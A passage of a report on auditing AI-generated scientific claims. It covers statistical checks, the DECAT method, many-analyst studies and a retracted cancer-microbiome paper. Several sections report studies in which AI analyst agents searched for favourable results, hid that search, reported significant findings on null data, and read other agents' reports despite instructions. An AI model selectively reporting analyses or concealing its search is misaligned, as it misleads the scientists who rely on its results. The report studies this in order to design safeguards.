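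A checker can also use a negative control, which tests for an association that should not exist. If the immune clusters on a slide predict a gene's activity, the checker can test whether they also predict the date the laboratory processed the RNA. Tumour biology should have almost no effect on that date. If the clusters predict it well, the laboratory's methods or its mix of patients probably changed over time, and the same change may have produced the link with the gene. In climate data, next year's sea temperature cannot have caused this year's rainfall. If it correlates with the rainfall as strongly as last year's sea temperature does, smoothness or a common trend is the likely reason.

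This method can detect a nuisance factor that nobody recorded, but only if that factor also affects the control. Someone who knows the subject has to choose the control, preferably before seeing any results.

When a test finds nothing, the checker also needs to know whether it could have detected a real effect. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) describes such a check. Before testing an AI model for maps like those in the visual and auditory parts of the brain, the auditor validated the whole analysis by running it on two versions of a stand-in model, one with known maps and one without.

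### An audit of three Kosmos claims

In *When AI Does Science*, Humza Nusrat and Omar Nusrat tested three hypotheses about radiation biology that Kosmos had produced in 2025. They recalculated each result from public data and compared it with the results for thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets. The table treats the two genes in the second hypothesis separately. In the first row, p53 is a protein that helps cells respond to damaged DNA.

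| Kosmos's claim | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Verdict of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell lines with more active DNA-repair genes have a stronger p53 response to radiation | Rank correlation −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% | False |
| The activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | Correlation 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not significant |
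| The activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | Correlation 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Well supported |
| The average activity of 12 genes predicts the return of prostate cancer after treatment | Concordance 0.613 in 248 patients; hazard ratio 2.46 | 1.66% for concordance, 37.4% for the hazard ratio | Plausible but uncertain |

Comparing the genes Kosmos chose with random genes tests whether the chosen genes are better than others, but not whether the association could be due to chance, which requires shuffling the cell lines or patients. In some cancers, most random sets of genes predict survival, so a chosen set can be truly predictive and still be no better than a random one.

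The verdict on the DNA-repair genes is too strong. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 orders, and only two of these give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative, so even a perfect result would have had a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. A correlation at least as strong as −0.40 occurs in 18 of the 24 orders, which gives p = 0.75, nearly the same as the audit's 0.756. Nusrat and Nusrat also report a p-value of about 0.60, but this comes from an approximation that is unreliable for so few points.

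A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.98 to 0.91, which covers almost every possible value. A test for a positive correlation only, chosen in advance, could have reached a p-value of 1/24 (0.042), but only with a perfect result. The data from the four cell lines do not support Kosmos's claim and cannot refute it, so it remains untested.

The CDO1 result is stronger. For 16 unrelated cell lines, an ordinary test of a correlation of 0.70 gives a p-value of about 0.0025. But the audit tested CDO1 on the same data Kosmos had used to find it. If 0.39% of random genes do at least as well, a search through about 250 genes would find one on average. The p-value of 0.0039 is therefore too low if Kosmos picked CDO1 because of its correlation, though it would be valid if Kosmos had named the gene before analysing these data.

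Cancer subtype is another possible explanation. The genes that became more active after radiation were characteristic of basal-like cell lines, which represent one subtype of breast cancer. If CDO1 is also more active in those lines, the subtype could produce the correlation. Shuffling the cell lines within each subtype would test this, though 16 lines are few for such a test. Even if the correlation persisted, it would not establish Kosmos's proposal that CDO1 controls the other genes.

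The two results for the prostate genes seem to conflict, because few random sets matched their concordance of 0.613 but many had an equally large hazard ratio. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a score puts in the right order, so 0.613 is modestly better than guessing. The hazard ratio is the number by which the risk of recurrence is multiplied when the score rises by one unit.

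However, some scores vary more between patients than others, so their hazard ratios per unit may not be comparable. Suppose two scores rank patients equally well, and in both a rise of one standard deviation multiplies the risk by 1.5. If the standard deviation is 0.5 units for one score and 0.25 for the other, the hazard ratios per unit are 1.5² = 2.25 and 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06. An average of 12 unrelated genes varies less between patients than an average of 12 genes that rise and fall together, so random sets of genes can easily have larger hazard ratios per unit without predicting better.

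Nusrat and Nusrat do not describe putting the scores on a common scale. Without that step, the figure of 37.4% is not good evidence against Kosmos's genes. Dividing each score by its standard deviation before calculating the hazard ratio would solve the problem. The concordance needs no correction because it depends only on the order of the patients. In the audit's abstract, Nusrat and Nusrat nevertheless conclude from the hazard ratio that the 12 genes do not capture a prognostic signal, but in the results section they say the genes do contain one.

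Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the 12 genes mainly reflect how fast the tumour cells divide, which many other sets of genes would also capture, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's data and that independent data or experiments would be better. Still, the audit shows that a checker can rule out weak claims with little effort, since it needed only public datasets and simple calculations.

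### DECAT: sorting shared signals from spurious ones

All these tests start from a fault that the checker already suspects. In May 2026, Steiner and colleagues at AstraZeneca proposed a method called DECAT that does not require the name of the nuisance factor. It examines the embeddings from a model that has learned from two modalities, such as slides and RNA, and gives a verdict for each modality and each thing to predict. The signal can be:

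- **shared**, if it also appears in the other modality and is stable across groups of patients;
- **spurious**, if it predicts the outcome but is unstable across groups;
- **modality-specific**, if it is stable but confined to one modality;
- **absent**, if the embedding does not predict the outcome.

If the evidence fits none of these, the verdict is "indeterminate". Even "shared" means only that the evidence is consistent with shared biology.

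DECAT needs three patient cohorts that were not in the model's training data. It calculates five measures and compares each with the values it gets after shuffling pairings, labels or cohort membership.

| Measure | Calculation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How much more alike one patient's two embeddings are than embeddings from different patients | Necessary for "shared" |
| Consistency | Whether a patient's two embeddings are equally similar to a typical case | For information only |
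| Location | Accuracy using the shared part of the embedding minus accuracy using the part specific to the modality | Separates "shared" from "modality-specific" |
| Transfer | Whether predictors trained separately on the first and second cohorts rank the third cohort's patients alike | Necessary for every verdict that a signal exists |
| Stability | How far the predicted scores differ between the second and third cohorts | A large difference leads to "spurious" |

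DECAT first checks for a spurious signal, which is one that transfers but is unstable. If it finds none, it checks for a shared signal and then for a modality-specific one. To count as either, a signal must transfer, be stable and beat shuffled labels. A signal that does not beat shuffled labels counts as absent, and any other result is indeterminate. Steiner and colleagues check for spurious signals first, accepting more indeterminate verdicts in return for fewer false claims of shared biology.

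DECAT was tested on simulated data with known answers, using 2,555 trained representations from 365 simulation runs. It was also applied to data from 8,979 TCGA patients with 32 types of cancer. Some of the models, including CCA and the contrastive method CLIP, produce a single embedding for each modality, while others split the embedding into a shared part and a modality-specific part.

For CCA and CLIP, DECAT correctly classified 95–98% of truly shared signals in the main simulations. But it also misclassified other signals as shared, more often as the sample grew. For CCA, the misclassification rate rose from near zero with 50 patients per cohort to 22% with 1,000. In the TCGA data, this rate was 83–84% for CCA and CLIP. More patients make a signal easier to detect, but an undivided embedding gives no way to tell where the signal comes from.

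Most of these errors in the simulations involved real signals confined to one modality. DECAT cannot calculate the location measure for an undivided embedding, so it attributes such signals to shared biology by default. The more serious error, mistaking a batch effect for shared biology, happened in 25% of the relevant cases for CCA and 20% for CLIP. With divided embeddings, false "shared" verdicts were close to zero in the simulations, but many verdicts were indeterminate. For one such type of model, 51–69% of the verdicts on TCGA data were indeterminate.

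In TCGA, DECAT flagged models' predictions of tumour mutation counts as spurious. It had no information on cancer type, which turned out to explain much of the models' success. A model was 24 percentage points better at telling which of two patients had more mutations when the patients came from anywhere in the dataset than when both had the same type of cancer.

This test's design makes its result less convincing. To make the cohorts differ, Steiner and colleagues increased the share of patients in the third cohort whose tumours had many mutations. A predictor based purely on biology would also give those patients higher scores, and DECAT would count the difference as instability. In a separate comparison of 16 genes and five pathology models, DECAT raised more alarms where accuracy fell most within cancer types, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. That supports the method, although a model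 that predicts well can lose more accuracy and also triggers more alarms.

DECAT's main weakness is that it can miss a nuisance factor that does not differ between the cohorts it compares. When Steiner and colleagues simulated cohorts that differed in a direction unrelated to the batch effect, DECAT detected only 4–5% of the spurious signals. For CCA and CLIP, the proportion of spurious signals it mistook for shared biology rose from 22% to 72%. With divided embeddings it never made that mistake, but 86% of its verdicts were indeterminate. A checker should therefore choose cohorts that differ in the factors most likely to mislead, such as scanner, staining method, laboratory and mix of patients. If every hospital sent its samples to the same laboratory, comparing hospitals will not reveal that laboratory's errors.

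## Measuring how much the conclusion depends on the analyst

A claim can pass the tests for chance and shared artefacts and still depend on who analysed the data, because those tests usually take one analysis as given. Suppose an AI analyst reports that a gene predicts survival. Another competent analyst might have excluded different patients or adjusted for tumour stage and found no association. A robustness check tests whether the result changes when the same data are analysed in other defensible ways.

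There are usually many such ways, because choices multiply. Here are five choices from a survival study, with three defensible options for each:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Patients | All; only those with complete records; only those who survived the first month |
| Correction of the RNA data | Three standard methods |
| Gene activity | As a continuous value; split at the median; highest third against lowest third |
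| Adjustment | Age and sex; these plus tumour stage; these plus hospital |
| Outcome | Death from any cause; death from cancer; return of the tumour |

Five choices with three options each give 243 possible analyses, and ten such choices give 59,049. If the gene has no effect, one planned test at the 5% threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but picking the best of 20 independent tests gives one 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The 243 analyses are far from independent because they use mostly the same patients, but picking the best one still raises the false-alarm rate well above 5%.

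*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four recent agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 88%. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because the data had already influenced which tests they ran.

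### How much human analysts disagree

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, *Nature*, April 2026) provides the best human baseline. It took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the original data for each claim. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

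| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.05 of the original | 34% |
| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.20 of the original | 57% |
| Studies in which every reanalyst reached the original conclusion | 34% |

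If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, all five would have agreed in only 22% of studies (0.74⁵). The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis, while others are fragile. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Same Data, Different Results* (2026) overstates the difference by calling the new conclusions "completely different" from the original ones.

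Analysts who rated themselves as more expert agreed with the original conclusion no more often than others, but reanalyses of experiments reached it 13 percentage points more often than reanalyses of observational data. The true disagreement may be larger than measured, because the analysts had read the original paper and the team had dropped studies whose results it could not reproduce. It could also be smaller if some analysts wanted to find something new.

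*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest human parallel to the data this report covers. Seventy teams received the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions and answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a certain brain region was active. The commentary *The Failure of Blobology* lists the share of teams that answered yes, which ranged from about 6% to 84% depending on the question. For several questions the share was between 20% and 40%, so a reader who saw only one team's report could easily have seen the minority answer.

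No two teams used the same workflow, but *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* points out that their combined results converge on the same active regions. A yes-or-no verdict can exaggerate disagreement, since two nearly equal estimates may fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Disagreement also depends on the question. Where only about 6% of the teams answered yes, nearly all the teams agreed.

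### Nearly 5,000 runs by AI analysts

Studies with many human analysts take months or years to organise. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used AI analysts instead and could therefore vary their instructions. They chose three datasets, each with one hypothesis:

- Soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.
- Programmers take longer over a task when they use AI.
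- People who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely.

The team fixed the quantity to be estimated in each case and left the rest of the analysis to the agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent received one of five "personas", which set its attitude to the hypothesis. A separate AI auditor then read the full transcript of each run and rejected those with invented results, an estimate of the wrong quantity or faulty statistics. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

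| Persona | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| Thinks the hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Thinks the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Must find the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Must find support by any means and not mention this in the report | 57% |

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher for the last persona than for the first, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programmers. Bertran and colleagues do not say whether these figures include rejected runs, but they report that a gap remained among the runs that passed. For television news, the direction of the effect varied even among those runs.

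Telling the agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Most of the shift came from instructions to search for support. A scientist gives this kind of instruction when asking an AI analyst to "find evidence that this gene matters."

### Why auditing does not remove the spread

An auditor can reject unacceptable analyses, but many acceptable analyses of the same data will still give different answers. By reading their transcripts, the auditor caught many agents that had searched for a favourable result. But it can't tell when a user has run the agent several times and kept only one run. If 30% of acceptable runs support a claim, a user needs about three attempts on average to get one that does.

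Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested how well reviewers recognise such selection. They built on a study in which 42 human teams, whose attitudes to immigration were known, analysed the same survey data to determine whether immigration changes public support for welfare. The pro- and anti-immigration teams' estimates differed on average by 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. Miao and colleagues gave AI agents either a pro- or an anti-immigration persona and told them to analyse the data rigorously. The two personas' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap (calculated from unrounded figures).

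A gap of 0.8 points remained even after the team shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, so that there was no real relationship to find. It also remained when every agent had to estimate the same quantity.

Few of these analyses looked wrong. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 reports, and reports from opposing personas passed at similar rates. Statisticians who did not know that an AI system had done the work checked 40 of the reports, and a majority of the statisticians passed 78% of those. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, as a reader of a paper would, but not the other 99 analyses that the agent had tried.

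Bertran and colleagues, by contrast, found that a stated belief had little effect. The difference probably comes from how long the agents searched. Miao's agents worked through ten rounds of ten analyses, and each round began with a reminder of their "perspective". After the first round, the two personas had almost the same results. The gap then grew as each persona explored analyses that suited its belief, and it widened again when the agents chose which result to report. An AI analyst that works for hours has more opportunities to select analyses and results that suit a belief, especially if its instructions include the scientist's favourite theory.

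### What AI analysts disagree about

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, traced disagreements to single choices. They had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a large stock-market fund, including whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 5% a year. Both results are correct because the share price had risen. This choice explained 95% of the variation between the agents' answers, and the agents within each group agreed almost perfectly.

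The choice of statistic also differed between the two models. To measure how efficiently the market sets prices, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one standard statistic, and all those running on Claude Opus 4.6 used another. A hundred runs of one model can therefore agree because they all use the same method. AI analysts may also try a narrower range of methods than people do. No agent calculated changes from one period to the next, the most common approach among human teams in a similar study. In the soccer data, Rewolinski and colleagues scored 29 human reports and a set of agents' reports on how strongly they supported the claim about red cards. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agents' scores formed two tight clusters, one a moderate yes and the other a weak no.

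Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports, and for some questions the spread fell by 80% or more, mostly because the agents imitated those reports. The top reports disagreed on whether to measure trading volume in dollars or shares, and 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement between AI analysts is therefore informative only if they have not seen one another's work.

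### What may differ for images, omics and climate data

Most of these studies use social or financial data, so their percentages do not apply to findings about tumours or rainfall. The closest exception is one of Miao's four questions, whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria is related to body weight. In data from 5,912 people, agents with personas that believed in the link reported larger effects than agents with sceptical personas.

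Disagreement is probably greater in such fields. Images and omics data go through many processing steps before anyone tests a hypothesis, and each step adds choices. Data preparation alone changed some of Kosmos's results. Many patient cohorts and all records of past climate are also observational, and observational data were the less robust type in the human study.

Other features should reduce disagreement. Physical laws rule out some analyses of climate data, such as one in which water disappears from a river basin. Many laboratories process RNA data with the same standard software, though they may all share its faults. Some apparent differences of judgement may also be mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues had models write their own code for climate tasks, most results that looked right were wrong. A checker should therefore remove faulty runs before measuring the spread among the rest.

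### A procedure

The steps below are for a team that can still plan the analysis. They are meant to keep the team from choosing an analysis for its result, and to measure the disagreement that remains.

1. Fix the quantity to be estimated. "FABP5 affects survival" is too vague. "The difference in five-year survival between the third of patients with the highest FABP5 activity and the third with the lowest" settles two of the five choices in the first table and leaves 27 analyses instead of 243.

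2. Register the plan by storing a dated copy that nobody can change. It should list the analyses that count as reasonable, the models, the prompts, the number of runs and the rule for drawing a conclusion. Aczel and colleagues expect that preregistration stops people from choosing an analysis for its result, but that it does little about the spread, because registering one analysis doesn't make it better than the others. The plan should therefore cover the whole set. Someone also has to check that the agents follow it. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that runs of Claude Code and Codex planned about twice as many analyses as human teams did, but that the human teams kept closer to their plans.

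3. Lock the held-out data in a place the agents cannot reach. An instruction not to look is not enough. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that shared a file system read one another's reports.

4. Hide the result until the analysis is final. Physicists call this blind analysis. Grosso and colleagues recommend that agents tune their methods only on simulated data and touch the observed data once, for the final test. For slides and RNA, a team could shuffle the pairings within each hospital, let the agents write and debug their code on the shuffled data, and then run the finished code on the real pairings. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applied a similar rule to 324 papers. The agents that prepared the data were not allowed to test the effect of interest, and one agent fixed the list of analyses before any other agent ran them. If an error turns up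 after the result is known, the team should correct it openly and publish both versions.

5. Run many AI analysts separately. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends models from at least two providers. The prompts should include neutral, sceptical and favourable versions. If 70% of 30 runs support the claim, the margin of error on that share is about 16 percentage points. With 100 runs it is about 9. More runs do not reveal the choices that a model never makes.

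6. Publish the whole distribution. This means every estimate with its confidence interval and its choices, as well as the rejected runs and the reasons for rejecting them. Bertran and colleagues argue that the exact prompts belong with the code and data. In brain imaging, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, have already shared results from 24 typical workflows for the same 1,080 people.

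These steps cost little compared with a human study. One of Miao's agents tried a hundred analyses in about 15 minutes for $1.68, and Gao and Xiao's whole experiment cost $1,558.

### Judging a single reported analysis

Often a checker has only one finished report. Miao and colleagues propose comparing its result with those of many acceptable analyses of the same data. Their "m-value" is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it).

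If 40 of 4,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. The m-value measures how unusual the result is among other analyses of the same sample, whereas a p-value measures how unusual it would be if there were no effect and the same analysis were run on other samples.

For the immigration question, the team collected 4,392 acceptable analyses by agents for about $100. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. Of the results reported by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random picks. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that some teams used methods the agents rarely or never tried, as about a fifth of the human analyses did. A low m-value is a reason to ask why the analyst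 chose that method, and the analyst may have a good answer.

Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value by rerunning the agent. They first run the agent's final code on many random subsets of the data and identify the subsets where it gives a p-value at least as low as the reported one. Then they restart the agent from scratch on those subsets and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

Suppose the reported p-value is 0.03, and the agent chooses this analysis in 60% of the favourable parts but only 25% of all parts. If there is no effect, a p-value this low occurs 3% of the time. Among the occasions on which the agent chooses this analysis, it occurs

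0.03 × 0.60/0.25 = 0.072,

or 7.2% of the time, so the corrected result is no longer significant. An agent that picks the same analysis whatever the data look like needs no correction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved this way on data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable.

The method fails if a person changed the prompt after seeing early results, because nobody can rerun that person's decisions. It also corrects only for selection, so it will not remove a hospital effect that biases every analysis.

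### Who decides which analyses are reasonable

The spread depends on which analyses are included, so whoever chooses them strongly influences the result. In a later study, *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) divided this work among four agents. One listed the possible choices in a published paper, and another rated each option against written criteria before any estimates were calculated. A third ran the analyses that remained, and a fourth checked the work. Gao and Xiao applied this method to ten management papers, producing 1,755 estimates in all. Depending on the paper, the main conclusion stayed significant in 0% to 78% of the valid analyses.

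In three of the ten papers, the rating agent declared the authors' own main choice invalid. One such ruling can decide the outcome. In one paper, the effect kept its direction in 95% of the valid analyses but stayed significant in only 3%, mainly because of the agent's ruling on which observations count as independent. The same dispute can arise in medicine. If 500 patients share five scanners, an analysis of scanner effects that treats them as 500 independent cases will greatly understate the uncertainty. That dispute has a right answer, but whether to adjust for tumour stage is harder to settle, because the gene might affect survival by changing the stage.

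Experts often disagree about whether an analysis has a serious error. The statisticians in Miao's study agreed only modestly, and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict in 28 of 40 cases. A fixed list of choices can also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from one set of AI analyses did not fit the list researchers had prepared.

The people who decide which analysis options are acceptable should understand the measurements and the statistics, have no stake in the claim and not have seen the results. AI systems can propose options and flag errors, but they may share a blind spot and approve the same mistake. Publishing the rejected options, with the results they would have given, lets readers see how much the decision affected the conclusion.

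The share of analyses that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. Ten slightly different versions of one method for correcting the RNA data count as ten analyses, but they don't add ten pieces of evidence. The majority can also be wrong, as most models were about river extremes in Zhou's climate test. It is more useful to group the estimates by analytical choice and see which choice changes the answer, as Gao and Xiao did with dollars and shares.

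### How repeated queries use up held-out data

Held-out data protect against selection only as long as nobody adapts the analysis to them. An agent can adapt its analysis without seeing any patient's record. Suppose it has 25 gene scores, none related to survival, and asks for the correlation of each with survival time in 100 held-out patients. By chance, about half of the correlations will be slightly negative. The agent reverses the sign of those scores and averages all 25. In the same 100 patients, the average will typically have a correlation of about 0.37 with survival, and an ordinary test will give a p-value below 0.001. In new patients, the correlation will be about zero.

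Each of the 25 questions looks harmless, and a team that reports only the last test appears to have succeeded on held-out data. The safest rule is to allow one test on each locked dataset, with code that nobody changes afterwards. If a team expects to revise its analysis, it can divide the held-out data into several parts and open one at a time, although each part gives a less precise answer. The system that guards the data should record every query, including failed ones.

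Many analysts can use the same held-out data if all of them submit their final code before any result comes back and the team publishes every result. If the team instead picks the best result, it has used the data for another round of selection. With public collections such as TCGA, an AI analyst may have been trained on published results from the same data, so holding back part of the data does not make that part new to the analyst.

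## What retracted findings show about missed errors

Peer reviewers rarely rerun an analysis, so a paper can appear in a leading journal even if no one has made the checks described so far. A retraction usually leaves a public record of what went wrong and how someone noticed. The four papers below all drew wide attention. None came from an AI analyst, but AI analysts use the same kinds of data and often the same preparation steps.

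| Finding | Published | Retracted | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbial DNA in a tumour reveals the type of cancer | March 2020 | June 2024 | Machine learning built the classifiers and exploited an error in the data preparation |
| Climate change will cut world income by 19% by mid-century | April 2024 | December 2025 | None |
| Brain scans reveal suicidal thoughts | October 2017 | April 2023 | The finding was a machine-learning classifier |
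| Hydroxychloroquine raises the death rate of COVID-19 patients | May 2020 | June 2020 | None in the published analysis |

### Microbes in tumours

In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that different cancers contain different microbes. They had searched 17,625 TCGA samples for microbial DNA and RNA and trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers could tell 32 of 33 cancer types from all the others, mostly with 95% to 100% accuracy. For 20 types, microbial DNA in the patient's blood seemed to be enough, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer.

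TCGA had collected the samples to study human genes. A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments, called reads, and software matches them to a reference human genome. Poore and colleagues compared the unmatched reads with about 60,000 microbial genomes. They counted the reads for each genus, normalised the counts to remove differences between laboratories, and trained the classifiers on the normalised values.

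In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) explain that they became suspicious because many classifiers relied on organisms that made no sense in a human tumour, such as ocean species. They recounted the reads for three cancers from the raw data, traced the classifiers' most important genera back to the original counts, and found two separate faults.

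### Human DNA counted as bacterial

A read that fails to match the human reference can still be human. When Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads with a newer, more complete human genome, they found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample, depending on the cancer type.

These human reads caused errors mainly because the microbial database also contained human DNA. Thousands of published bacterial genomes are unfinished drafts that include stretches of human DNA labeled as bacterial. The software needed only 31 matching letters in a row to assign a read to a microbe. Since the database did not include the human genome, a human read had no better match there.

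Poore and colleagues counted 327,985 reads of *Streptococcus* in one bladder tumour. Gihawi and colleagues found a single read when they used a database of finished genomes that included the human one. They then recreated the error using a database of all 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes that were public in 2016, including drafts. About 1.43 million pairs of reads matched, and 98.1% of the matching reads were human. Adding the human genome to this database cut the count to 10,792.

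The whole dataset had the same problem. In the bladder samples, 98.5% of read counts of ten or more were at least ten times too high.

The normalisation is a better explanation for the classifiers' high accuracy than inflated counts, which do not explain it on their own. In a blog post, *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, Tonkin-Hill (2023) considers it unlikely that stray human DNA differs enough between cancers to tell them all apart.

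### How a row of zeros became a classifier

Suppose one centre sequenced three kidney tumours and another sequenced three liver tumours. The second centre's values are one unit higher on average across all microbes, so the software subtracts one unit from each of that centre's values. It does this even for a virus with no reads in any of the tumours.

| Tumour | Centre | Reads of the virus | Adjustment | Normalised value |
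|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kidney 2 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kidney 3 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Liver 1 | B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Liver 2 | B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Liver 3 | B | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The rule "below −0.5 means liver" now classifies all six tumours correctly, using values for a virus that none of them contains. This is leakage through data preparation. Testing on held-out tumours will not reveal it if the analyst normalised all the data before setting those tumours aside, because their values carry the same mark. Shuffling the cancer labels after normalisation will not reveal it either, because the mark still matches the real labels, and the classifier will therefore do better than versions trained on shuffled ones.

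Something similar happened in the real data. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads of Hepandensovirus, which infects shrimp, and it had just two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of a rare adrenal cancer had the same value for this virus, 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low. In the most strictly cleaned version of the data, the virus had more weight than any other microbe in the classifier for this cancer.

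Gihawi and colleagues then tested the normalisation with data that contained no information. They selected samples and genera for which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with the published normalised values and ran Poore's code. The resulting 32 classifiers typically recognised 94% of the tumours of their own type and rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen did at least as well as the originals on a standard measure of accuracy.

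Nobody has established exactly how the marks arose. The normalisation software removes unwanted differences while preserving those linked to a variable the analyst names. Tonkin-Hill simulated samples with no disease signal and gave them made-up disease labels. The software did no visible harm when the labels were unrelated to the batches, but when the labels varied with the batch, the normalised samples grouped by the made-up disease.

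But Poore and colleagues had told the software to preserve the type of sample, such as tumour or blood, not the type of cancer. Tonkin-Hill acknowledged this in an update. Sample type also varied by hospital, so preserving it might still have let in a false signal, but the simulation does not show that it did.

Checking the raw counts of each classifier's top-ranked microbes would have caught the error. If a feature has almost no raw data behind it, its importance to the classifier must come from how the data was prepared. For an AI-generated finding, a checker can also run the whole pipeline on data that contains no real signal. Any accuracy above chance then indicates leakage.

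### The authors' defence and the later reanalyses

Four months before the retraction, the original group, whose first author now publishes as Sepich-Poore, replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They trained new classifiers separately within each of seven sequencing centres. Classifiers using raw counts did as well as those using normalised values and relied on similar genera. This is their best argument, because normalisation cannot have left marks in raw counts. But the raw counts still included human reads, and each centre had received its samples from several hospitals. The result therefore shows that the raw data contain some signal, but not that it comes from microbes.

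They reported that only 583 of the 59,963 genomes in their database, about 1%, were contaminated with human DNA. Removing every affected genus left the classifiers about as accurate as before. They attributed the lower counts in the reanalysis to its use of a newer human reference genome, which did not exist in 2020.

The share of contaminated genomes is a poor guide to the number of false matches, because some sequences are extremely common in the samples. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a lung tumour in which more than 12 million reads matched a fungus. All but 18 of them matched the same 58 letters, which came from artificial DNA used in sequencing. The original counts were wrong, though the age of the human reference may excuse the error. Sepich-Poore and colleagues themselves report that the microbial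 share of all reads fell from 2.5% in the 2020 paper to 0.08% in their next study.

Gihawi and colleagues also ran simulated human reads through a second pipeline from the original paper, and about 0.003% matched a microbe. The tumour genomes averaged roughly 540 million reads, so this rate would give about 16,000 false matches per sample. In the bladder samples, they found that even the most abundant genus averaged no more than 447 reads.

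*Nature* had experts review the criticism and the reply, and retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, more than four years after publication. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, reported that other papers had cited it 610 times by then. According to the retraction notice, some findings are affected and the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction.

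Ge's team, which includes several of the original critics, has since analysed 5,734 genomes from 25 cancers. Half of the earlier counts were at least 56 times too high. The new method found human papillomavirus, a known cause of cervical cancer, in most cervical tumours, so it can detect microbes that are present. But the team found no evidence of a community of microbes in any cancer.

The broader question is still open. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, compared updated data from the two sides. For about 20 of 24 cancers, one side's microbial profile resembled the other side's profile of the same cancer more than the other side's profiles of different cancers. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence of real biological differences. The agreement shows that the pattern does not depend on one pipeline, but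 both sides analysed the same TCGA samples, so any microbes that contaminated the samples at a particular hospital would appear in both datasets.

The comparison also showed that such data can be unreliable for individual microbes. Both datasets were accurate for papillomavirus but poor for *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer and hepatitis B in liver cancer when checked against clinical tests for infection.

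### Papers that inherited the error

Gihawi and colleagues list more than a dozen later papers that used Poore's data. One proposed using 15 microbes to predict breast cancer survival. Its model included *Methanothermus*, which lives in hot vents on the sea floor, and the reanalysis found no reads from it.

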